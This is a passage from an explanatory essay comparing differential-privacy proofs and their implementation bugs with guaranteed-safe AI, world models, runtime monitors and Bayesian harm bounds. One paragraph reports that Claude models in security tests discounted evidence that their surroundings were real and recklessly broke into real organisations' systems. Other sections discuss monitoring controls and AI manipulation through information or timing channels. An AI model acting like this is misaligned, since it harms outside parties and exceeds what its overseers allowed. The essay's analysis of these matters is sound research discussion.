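as long as B is larger than b but not astronomically so. The ideal mechanism has ε = 1/b. With a limit of one million, the difference is about two parts in a billion. The proof is possible because the floating-point standard specifies exactly how a computer must round basic operations. It also requires a logarithm function that rounds exactly, which programmers can obtain.

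Most libraries didn't adopt the published repairs. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues explain in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) that some were complex, hard to generalise or less accurate, so developers devised their own. Haney and colleagues broke three of the patched libraries: IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. The last two had filled the holes in the noise, an approach Mironov had warned against ten years earlier. At ε = 1, about a quarter of the outputs in all three libraries revealed whether the true answer was 0 or 1.

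Haney and colleagues propose a repair called interval refining. To add noise, the program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly keeps one half at random. After each step, it computes the range of Laplace outputs corresponding to the remaining interval, using arithmetic that tracks its own errors. It stops when every number in that range would round to the same floating-point number, and returns that number. The result has the same distribution as a perfect Laplace sample rounded afterwards. Rounding a private output cannot make it less private, so the original theorem applies.

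Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and is standard in private machine learning, has the same weakness. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, attacked it in Opacus, a library for private training, and report success rates of up to 92.56%. Their model was learning to recognise handwritten digits. The attacker was a central server that received a gradient, the adjustments to the model calculated from a batch of training images, with noise added. The attacker knew two candidate batches and had to identify which one had produced the gradient. All the images in one batch showed the same digit, and the other batch was identical except that a zero replaced one image.

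Guessing at random would be right half the time. True Gaussian noise would limit any attacker to about 84% accuracy even at the lowest noise level Jin and colleagues tested. Their attack became more accurate as the noise increased. It failed when the batches contained a mixture of digits and the replacement image resembled the rest.

A more thorough repair is to avoid fractions altogether. In *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) developed a version of Gaussian noise that takes only whole-number values, and a way to sample it using exact arithmetic. The US Census Bureau uses these methods for its published statistics.

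### Errors in sensitivity and sampling

Even perfectly generated noise doesn't protect privacy if there is too little of it. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found that essentially every DP library underestimated how much one record can change a sum. The libraries calculated sensitivity as if computer addition followed the rules of ordinary arithmetic, which it doesn't.

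For example, suppose a computer stores whole numbers up to 255 and starts again at 0 when a total gets too large. If the sum is 255 and one more person contributes 1, the sum becomes 0. That one record has changed the sum by 255, but the library added only enough noise to hide a change of 1. Real computers do the same, but their limits are much larger.

Rounding causes a similar problem. When one record in a dataset of n records is replaced, a single rounding step can make the sum change by n − 1 times the amount the library allows for. Even the order of the records matters, because floating-point addition can give different totals when the same numbers are added in a different order.

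In one test, Casacuberta and colleagues ran a supposedly private sum 20,000 times on two neighbouring datasets and correctly identified the dataset in all but three runs. They compare this result with ε = 0.5, a setting at which no attacker should be right more than about 62% of the time. They had to construct unusual datasets to do this, but some systems let analysts write their own queries, and an analyst could write one that turns ordinary records into the numbers the attack needs.

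Mironov had already given an example in which a sum moved by 129 instead of 1, and suggested a more careful way of adding. Casacuberta and colleagues report that this part of his paper went mostly unnoticed, and they show that his method does not solve the problem. They found the flaws while writing proofs for the OpenDP library. Their repairs include limiting the number of records, adding positive and negative numbers separately, and converting fractions to whole numbers. They prove a new sensitivity bound for each repair.

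Even if every calculation is exact, private training can also go wrong when the program samples records differently from the way its privacy proof assumes. The standard method, DP-SGD, trains a model on one small batch of records at a time, limiting each record's influence on the gradient and adding Gaussian noise. The proof usually relies on Poisson sampling, in which each record has a small, independent chance of joining each batch. Most programs instead shuffle the records and split them into equal-sized batches, because deep-learning software handles batches of varying size badly.

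The inventors of DP-SGD said in 2016 that they assumed Poisson sampling "for ease of analysis", and others assumed that the difference between it and shuffling was negligible. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference can be large. With 10,000 batches, δ at one in a million and a fairly low level of noise, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96. Shuffling gives an ε above 10.99, hardly better than leaving the records in a fixed order. Moving from Poisson sampling to shuffling therefore raises e^ε from about 7 to more than 59,000.

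Part of the reason is that shuffling puts each record in exactly one batch, so the noisy results for the other batches can help an attacker work out which batch contains the target. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) confirms that state-of-the-art programs often shuffle but report guarantees for Poisson sampling. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) also found substantial gaps when training passes through the data many times. They developed a practical way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets, so that the program matches the proof.

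### Why more proof could close most of these gaps

In all these cases, the theorem described one mathematical object and the program implemented another. The pairs were real and floating-point numbers, ordinary sums and sums that wrap around, and Poisson sampling and shuffling. Both objects in each pair have exact definitions, so someone could prove how much they differed, or change one to match the other, without studying patients or attackers.

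Such proofs can now extend almost all the way to the running program. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a collection of DP software written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. SampCert includes programs that draw discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise, and more than 12,000 lines of proof. Earlier verification projects typically assumed that the basic theorems of DP were correct and that a perfect source of noise was available. SampCert proves the theorems from first principles, and proves that its programs draw noise from exactly the right distributions.

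Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers in its differential privacy products. Because Lean checks each version, de Medeiros and colleagues could optimise the code aggressively without worrying about introducing a privacy flaw. Their Gaussian sampler runs more than twice as fast as the original program by Canonne and colleagues.

Users who run the samplers from Lean must still trust 57 lines of C++ that no proof covers, Lean's compiler, and the operating system's random bytes. Amazon instead translates the samplers into Python through another language, so it has to trust the translation. Engineers can specify exactly what each of these parts should do, so they can at least try to verify them too.

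### Timing attacks

Discrete noise fixed the floating-point leak but introduced a timing leak. One common way to draw the noise is to toss a biased coin until it comes up heads and use the number of tosses as the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer to draw. An attacker who times the program can estimate the size of the noise but not its sign, which narrows the true figure to about two possible values, one above the published figure and one below.

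Jin and colleagues measured this in two implementations, including one from Google, and found that the average running time rose linearly with the size of the noise. They then attacked a private sum of the amounts in a German credit dataset, with each person's contribution capped at 5,000. The attacker saw the noisy sum and the running time, and had to decide whether one person's amount was 5,000 or 0. The attack succeeded 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and up to 99.65% as ε rose to 10.

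These success rates are weaker evidence of a leak than they appear. An attacker who didn't measure time could guess whichever possible true sum was closer to the published figure. With Laplace noise, this guess is right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), which is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.66% at ε = 10. The timing attack did no better than DP allows. The link between time and noise is better evidence, because someone who could measure the time precisely would know the size of the noise exactly.

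Unlike in the other failures, the program here can do what the theorem requires and still leak data. The theorem covers only the published number, but an attacker can also measure how long the program takes to run. This is a small gap in how differential privacy models what attackers can observe.

A privacy proof can cover running time once someone has noticed that it leaks information. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* (Kerschbaum, Lee and Wu, 2025) requires that both the output and the running time reveal little about any person. Its algorithm for publishing counts across many categories has a strict upper limit on its running time, so a program can pad every run to the same length. Jin and colleagues found that padding added about 10% to the running time in tests on the credit data.

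No proof can show that the list of what an attacker might observe is complete. Jin and colleagues mention that a stronger attacker might time the program's access to memory, which simple padding would not hide. The hospital can still control much of this list by drawing its noise in advance on a machine that nobody else uses and publishing its tables at a fixed time. The designers of a self-driving car have no such control over what happens on the road.

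### Using attacks to check the proofs

A differential privacy proof gives an upper bound on ε. A privacy audit uses an attack to find a lower bound on the true ε. If this lower bound exceeds the claimed value, the claim is false.

The usual attack is membership inference. The auditor trains many models with a certain record and many without it, and the attack tries to tell which are which. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of models trained with the record that the attack identifies correctly. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of models trained without it that the attack wrongly flags. Under (ε, δ)-DP, TPR can be at most e^ε · FPR + δ, so

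ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a new method for training models to recognise handwritten digits. It had a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10^−5, about 30 times better than its rivals. They mislabelled one image, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. In their attack, they guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its error on that image was below a threshold.

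The test flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, the first number should have been at most about 1.23 times the second, but it was 28 times the second. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. A thousand models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and training them would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

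The cause was a mistake in the sensitivity, where the program divided by the batch size one time too many. Each batch had 4,096 images, so the noise the program added was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the program. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier projects with very similar mistakes.

An audit can refute a privacy claim but not confirm it. Audits that train thousands of models are also impractical when each model is large. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) discusses testing many records at once in a single training run, which takes less computation. These tests are not independent, which complicates the statistics.

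*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks inside a program instead of treating it as a black box. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, substituting the recorded outputs. Code that is supposed to receive only noisy results should behave identically in both runs, so any difference is a leak. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changes between runs by more than the sensitivity the programmer declared.

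Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. One program could set the noise to zero. Another ran two noisy steps that each used ε of the privacy budget but counted only one of them. In a third, the original research code had the right sensitivity, and the error seems to have appeared when somebody moved the code to a new package. A verified sampler would not have prevented these mistakes. Cebere and colleagues say that in practice most violations come from how programmers connect the parts, not from the noise itself.

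Sometimes the algorithm's design is at fault. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), researchers who analysed the sparse vector technique, a popular way of answering a long series of queries, found that most versions were not differentially private at all.

### Lessons for other proofs of safety

A proof should be about the code that runs. Mironov's theorem about Laplace noise in floating-point arithmetic protects people in a way that the original theorem about real numbers does not. If the running code is too difficult to prove a theorem about, developers can change it to match the existing theorem, as Chua and colleagues did with Poisson sampling. The same applies to a proof about a car's control algorithm.

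Developers should also keep the code that everyone has to trust as small as possible and make sure that nothing can bypass it. Cebere and colleagues recommend frameworks such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which calculate sensitivity automatically and let programmers combine only vetted functions. To use these frameworks, companies may have to rewrite much of their existing software. Fully verified languages require even more rewriting, and few people use them. *Robustness and testing*, from Damien Desfontaines's work on DP software, also recommends keeping designs simple and modular and having colleagues review the code.

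Assumptions need to be public and easy to find. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy", which introduced DP-SGD, stated its assumptions so other researchers could test them, but many users still reported guarantees that did not apply to their programs. A tool in Google's TensorFlow Privacy library now displays a reminder that its calculation assumes Poisson sampling. The reminder is more useful than a sentence in a paper because users see it when they calculate the guarantee they will report.

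Finally, developers should invite people to attack their systems, even when they have a proof. Tramèr and colleagues could find the cause of the error because the developers had published their code, and they recommend routine audits of provably private systems. Outsiders found most of the flaws described here, often years after the software was released. DP programs are unusually easy to attack because an auditor can change one record and run the program again thousands of times. Claims about cars and pedestrians are harder to test because an auditor cannot rerun events on a real street.

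## Can more proof close the gap between a world model and the world?

More proof could repair private software because both the ideal algorithm and its implementation could be described mathematically. Mironov could calculate exactly how floating-point noise differs from ideal noise. A world model also has an exact definition, but the person at the zebra crossing does not. A verifier can prove that the car obeys its rulebook as long as nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, but only observing people can show whether anyone will.

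More proof can push this question back a step. Engineers might prove that a simple model of the crossing leaves out nothing that can happen in a more detailed one, but then they need a reason to trust the detailed model. Eventually, that reason has to come from observing the street. Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s, when they were trying to prove ordinary programs correct.

### The dispute over program verification

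On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

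In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thinks a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write a program and its specification in terms of the same model of the world, and a proof of correctness shows that the program matches its specification. If neither includes the moon, the program can match its specification perfectly and the alarm will still go off. Smith would call such a result "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness".

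Models have to leave things out to be usable, but a computer that relies on a model acts in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. Smith gives the example of traffic lights controlled by metal detectors under the road, which bicycles don't trigger because they contain too little iron. He also once saw the lights change while a tractor was halfway across a junction, because the tractor was slower than the system assumed. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but Smith says nobody has a comparable theory of how a model relates to the world.

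Simulations don't close the gap between a world model and the world, because programmers build them from the same kind of model. Running a million simulated street crossings wouldn't test whether the simulator resembles a real street.

Three years after Smith, the philosopher James Fetzer made a broader argument. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. People can prove theorems about algorithms, but how a machine will behave is an empirical matter. Fetzer therefore concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

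Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and objected that nobody in their field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that two of the field's founders had. But neither side claimed that a proof could make the behaviour of a physical machine certain. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She added that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers had asked for.

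The logician Jon Barwise gave a calmer reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, also in 1989. He treats program verification as applied mathematics. People can learn something about the world from a theorem about a model if the model fits the world, but there is usually no way to prove that it does. Physicists usually can't prove that their models fit either, and their predictions are still useful.

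For Barwise, the question is how well a model fits what it represents. Computers are easier to model because people built them and understand them well. Their users and surroundings are much harder. A good model of a user might have to include what she believes about the program, what she wants from it and whether she can handle a mouse, and Barwise writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

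Fetzer's argument can't explain why the car is a harder case than the hospital, because the hospital's program also runs on a physical machine. If that made proof pointless, DP would be as hopeless as GSAI. Smith's argument does explain the difference, because the proof for the car has to model much more of the world.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. He gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) that has a complete proof. A colleague told him that its developers still test the code that the proof takes for granted, configurations it doesn't cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They even test verified functions to confirm that they do what people expected.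 Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code.

He also explains why testing can't replace proof. After a short drive, an experienced driver can predict how a car will handle a steep hill or a dirt road. Software is less predictable, like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew under it. Proof is good at finding this kind of fault in a control program, but it helps much less when the fault is in the designers' model of pedestrians.

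### What critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt

Nora Ammann, one of the GSAI paper's seventeen authors, collects and answers the main objections to GSAI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Several come from an essay by Andrew Dickson, whom she quotes at length.

Dickson makes the same basic complaint as Smith. A proof needs a complete set of rules, and nobody has one for chemistry, biology or human behaviour, so any guarantee will be about a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. Even with perfect rules, a verifier would need enough detail about the current state of the world, which engineers call the initial conditions, to predict what happens next.

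His main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds develops a popular software testing tool and likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the safety problem, because the developer must now convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't. He also says that nobody can verify a neural network with billions of parameters. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that GSAI checks what the network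 proposes to do, which doesn't require verifying or understanding the network itself.

The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have suggested that machines that make DNA should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean that the machine must prove each sequence harmless to humans, and says such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

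Omohundro replies in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark never proposed this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This theorem is far easier to prove because it requires a model of the machine and of how attackers might tamper with it, but not of the human body. DP became provable in a similar way, because its inventors promised less and so had less of the world to describe. But the board still has to get the biology right, and the proof doesn't check whether it has.

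Ammann is more ambitious. She suggests that a verifier could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This would take much less work than simulating a body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells, but false alarms are acceptable in a cautious check. The check still depends on a biological claim about how viruses enter cells and on a complete list of the proteins. It also covers only infection, so it wouldn't detect a gene for a poison.

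Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reply to all such doubts, which is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and in a world model those beliefs are at least explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system is safe, they say, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either.

Writing assumptions down is valuable. If the designers at Thule had written that only missiles would return such echoes, a colleague might have thought of the moon. A commenter on Ammann's post who works on GSAI adds that once the parts of a system have proofs, any remaining error must lie in the world model or the specification, so investigators would know where to look. But this reply compares GSAI with other methods, which may be worse, and gives no reason to believe that a particular world model is right.

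The second half of the reply is also too strong. In 1960, people saved the situation by using general knowledge that no one had put into a model, such as where Khrushchev was. Smith concluded that treaty negotiators should look for ways to slow weapons systems down, so that people have time to use such knowledge.

### Allowing for whatever might happen

Ammann's main answer to Dickson is that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model might specify only that the temperature in a machine will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, anything a verifier proves for all temperatures below 50 holds for the real temperature, even though the model doesn't predict what that temperature will be. Similarly, a proof doesn't require exact knowledge of the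 initial conditions if it covers all the possible ones.

World models can represent Knightian uncertainty through nondeterminism, by listing possibilities without assigning them probabilities. A probabilistic model might give the person at the kerb a 2% chance of stepping out. If the true figure is 10%, the conclusion of a proof based on 2% can be badly wrong. With a nondeterministic model, the proof has to show that the car is safe whether the person steps out or stays put.

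A model can also combine nondeterminism with probability. Suppose a type of brake fails between once in a million and once in ten million uses, and nobody knows the rate more precisely. The world model then contains a range of probability distributions, and the verifier must use the worst of them.

A more cautious world model can force the car to drive much more slowly. The person at the kerb stands 2 metres from the car's lane, and the car must have stopped by the time they could reach it. Hard braking slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second. If the world model allows only for people who walk at up to 2 metres per second, the car has one second to stop and can approach at 29 km/h. If it also allows for an electric scooter at 6 metres per second, the car has a third of a second and can't go faster than about 10 km/h. These figures assume that the car reacts instantly.

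Someone still has to show that the overapproximation is sound. For brakes, engineers may be able to derive a safe bound from well-tested physics, which is the idea behind Level 4. For a pedestrian, they can use the limits of the human body. No one has ever run at 15 metres per second, and the evidence for this limit is about as good as evidence about people gets. Sound overapproximation works best where the bound comes mostly from physical limits, but even these can shift when people buy new things, such as scooters.

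Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulator fitted to data. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat some human players. Ammann notes, however, that nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error. The robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, but a sound model has to cover rare shots as well as typical ones.

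Human minds are the hardest case for a world model. Ammann wants GSAI to handle AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. A circle on the road can contain every position a pedestrian might reach, but nobody knows how to bound a person's possible reactions to an argument.

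Another commenter tries to answer using an idea from the post. Ammann suggests that the verifier should check that the AI system's solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give the answer or decline, so it can choose at most one bit of the information it sends. The commenter proposes assuming that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than some number N of bits, and limiting how often they use the system.

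This replaces a theory of the mind with a count that a verifier could check. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for N, and that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand in a year. The system might also send extra information through the timing of its answers, the same channel that leaked data from private software. And a single wrong bit can do great harm. The station at Thule essentially had one bit to report, whether or not the missiles were coming.

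Ammann doesn't expect GSAI to produce safe chatbots or to handle problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together provide broad protection. One commenter finds this frustrating, and says advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when they argue that GSAI is feasible but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is important.

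### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A world model that fits today may not fit next year, so GSAI's proponents want to give AI systems monitors and a backup controller, like those in the car. The same frustrated commenter says that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This criticism is unfair if the guarantee holds only under stated conditions, because the monitor checks whether those conditions are met.

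Ammann describes one design, the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple one that people do. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. It works roughly like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety from there.
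3. If so, the advanced controller carries on, and the check repeats at the next step.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

The proof only has to cover a short time ahead, which makes it much easier. Operators can also approve a system for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes a new verification before the period ends.

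Both checks still depend on a model. Judging that the simple controller could recover from the current state requires predicting braking distances and other people's movements, and those predictions could be wrong. A monitor can also detect a false assumption too late. If the model allows only for walkers, the data will contradict it when the scooter appears, but the car will have only a third of a second left. And a monitor can only check assumptions that somebody has thought of and some sensor can measure.

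Even an assumption that is easy to check can turn out to be false. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, and found no attempt at concealment.

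Suppose testers try out an AI system's hacking skills in a simulated network, and somebody has proved that nothing the system does in the simulation can harm an outsider. The proof assumes that the simulation is cut off from the internet. If a configuration mistake connects the two, the system can still break into a real company's computers, even if the proof has no errors. Engineers can inspect a network connection, so this assumption is easier to check than one about how pedestrians or an economy will behave. An independent check before and during each test might catch the mistake.

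### Putting a number on the model's errors

If a world model can't be certain, perhaps its developers can at least say how likely it is to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Suppose that a system provably satisfies its specification in the world model for n steps, and that there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. (This ε has nothing to do with the ε in DP.) Then the system should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

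(1 − ε)^n.

The reasoning is that the model gets each step right in turn with probability at least 1 − ε, and the proof applies as long as the model has been right so far. The true probability of safety may be higher, because many modelling errors do no harm.

With ε at one in a million, the bound is about 0.99 for 10,000 steps but only 0.37 for a million. If the car makes ten decisions a second, 10,000 steps take 17 minutes and a million take 28 hours. A bound of 0.99 for 28 hours would require an ε of one in a hundred million.

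The formula also requires that the chance of an error at each step be at most ε given that no error has occurred so far. If ε is only the overall error rate for each step, the errors might be spread out so that every long run contains exactly one. The guaranteed probability of an error-free run is then only 1 − nε, which is 0.99 for 10,000 steps but zero for a million.

The proof doesn't supply ε, but we could estimate it by comparing the model with real driving. About three million steps without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. At ten steps a second this takes only 83 hours, but the estimate assumes that future driving will resemble the driving in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues object to claims based on accident-free miles for the same reason, so a proof that was meant to improve on testing would depend on a test with the same weakness.

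A more serious problem arises when an AI system searches for the best plan. Suppose a world model correctly assesses 999 of 1,000 plans but omits a hazard that affects the remaining one, so it rates that plan as safe and better than all the rest. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 0.1% chance of getting the bad one, but an optimiser that compares all 1,000 will choose it every time. The model's average error rate of 0.1% therefore doesn't measure the risk of the plan that the system will carry out.

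A longer search makes this worse. If each plan the optimiser evaluates has a one in 1,000 chance of being misjudged in this way, the chance that it finds at least one such plan is 63% after 1,000 plans and over 99% after 5,000. The verifier will pass such a plan because it uses the same world model. The formula (1 − ε)^n remains correct, but its premise has to hold for the steps the optimiser selects, and a test on ordinary behaviour can't establish that.

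Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications as Goodhart's law. A convenient proxy for harm may track real harm in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. The law applies equally to world models. A sound overapproximation would avoid the problem because it has to be right about every plan, including those nobody would have thought to test.

They also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to be able to make complicated plans that reliably work, and that if this is possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the world is too chaotic to model at all, but it doesn't show that people could inspect such a model. A system might predict very well the few things its plan depends on, in a form nobody can read, while its developers' model of everything else remains poor.

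### Hedging across many theories

A system could keep many world models instead of trusting one, and weigh them by how well they fit the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this because many learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues look for limits on the risk of harm that hold even though nobody knows which theory is true. They propose rejecting an action if a still-plausible theory predicts that it would cause too much harm.

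A simplified version shows how such a bound works. Each theory starts with a weight, its prior probability, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights as data come in. For a proposed action, each theory gives a probability of harm. Let H be the average of these probabilities, counting each theory according to its weight. Let w be the current weight of the true theory and h the probability of harm that it gives, which is the real risk. The true theory contributes w · h to the average and no other theory can contribute less than zero, so H is at least w · h. Therefore

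h ≤ H / w.

If the true theory has a weight of one in a thousand and the weighted average risk across all theories is one in a million, the real risk is at most one in a thousand. This bound holds for every action, including the one an optimiser chooses, whereas an average error rate gives no such guarantee for individual actions.

Nobody knows w, because nobody knows which theory is true. But if the data come from the true theory, its weight is unlikely to fall far. For any δ, the probability that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. (This δ isn't the one in DP either.) So if the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight will never fall below one in a hundred million.

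The resulting guarantee can be extremely cautious. To be sure on this basis that the real risk is below 1%, the system must refuse any action for which H is above one in ten billion. Among millions of theories, a few will probably predict disaster from almost any action, even driving past a zebra crossing at walking pace. As evidence accumulates, the theories that wrongly predict disaster should lose weight, and the system should allow more actions.

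Computing the weights exactly is usually impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate them, and expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. But at any moment the network will be wrong about some actions, and an optimiser may select those actions. The bound covers them only if someone can also limit the network's error.

The guarantee also assumes that the true theory, or one close enough to it, was among the candidates from the start. If the real crossing has scooters but every candidate describes only people on foot, the true theory has zero weight and the bound is useless. Bayes' rule can't add a theory that is missing from the candidates. More data will usually make the system more confident in whichever wrong theory has fitted best so far.

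## Is “safe” harder to define than “private”?

Even with a perfect model of the zebra crossing, someone would still have to decide what the car must avoid doing, and a proof can only be as good as that decision. Differential privacy has a similar problem. Its definition is exact, but people still have to choose what counts as one unit of data and how large ε may be, and the resulting property may not be what they would call privacy.

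### What counts as one unit of data

The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer.

Suppose the stand publishes its total with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. If the unit of data is one sale, neighbouring datasets differ by a single latte, and the noise will usually move the total by less than 30. That hides whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611. But an attacker who knows about the other 22 sales can easily tell that he buys lattes regularly, because the true total would be 632 if he bought 610 and only 42 if he bought 20.

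The stand could instead define the unit as everything one person buys. It would then have to limit each customer's influence, for instance by counting only their first 30 lattes. The sensitivity becomes 30 and the noise scale rises from 10 to 300, while the total under the new rule is at most 52. That much noise protects the customer but makes the statistic useless. The extra noise would matter little to a chain with a million customers, but a small publisher has a strong reason to prefer the weaker unit. Near and Darais think the unit is in many ways more important to real privacy than ε.

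*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a data release in which large publishers protected single actions instead of whole users, because this let them "add significantly less noise". They set the noise so that 99% of users also got a chosen guarantee for all their actions together, while the most active 1% got a weaker one.

An odd side effect of this arrangement is that a user's privacy guarantee can weaken because other people join the site. Suppose that 99% of users take at most 500 actions, and the publisher promises them ε = 1. Each action can then have an ε of 1/500. If the site gains many users who hardly do anything, 99% of users might now take at most 100 actions, and the same promise would allow an ε of 1/100 for each action. Someone who still takes 500 actions would go from ε = 1 to ε = 5.

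### How large ε may be

Near and Darais report a rough consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They also note that many organisations have used values up to 20, and that in experiments the larger values don't always protect people. How to set ε, they say, is still an open question. NIST released the final guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help organisations judge software vendors' claims, which may include a promise that nobody can ever be re-identified.

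Apple's settings show how much judgement is involved. Apple states its guarantees for each piece of data a device sends, but it also limits how many pieces a device sends per day, so the guarantees can be converted to cover one person's data from one day. Measured per day, Apple uses ε = 2 to learn which types of health data people record, and ε = 16 to learn on which websites people mute autoplay videos. The factor e^ε is about 7 for the health data and about 9 million for the videos.

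It is reasonable to protect health data more strictly than a dislike of noisy videos, but this rests on a judgement about what people mind revealing, which no theorem can supply. Choosing a day as the unit of privacy is also a judgement, since someone who uses the phone every day for a year contributes 365 units.

### The case of VaultGemma

Language models make the choice of unit much harder, because text doesn't come in one row per person. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained with DP from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the unit.

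Removing one sequence from the training data changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from an allowance, δ, of one in nine billion. The training data contain about 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences. At that level, a mechanism could publish one random record in full and still meet the guarantee. A reader who knew only ε and δ couldn't rule this out, but VaultGemma's training does nothing like it. It adds Gaussian noise at every step, and the protection from such noise weakens gradually instead of failing all at once.

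The guarantee's use of the sequence as its unit is a more serious limitation. Google's software packs short documents together and cuts long ones into several sequences, so a memoir of 10,000 tokens takes up about ten units. The training mixture can also include the same document up to seven times, although most sources supply fewer than three copies. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

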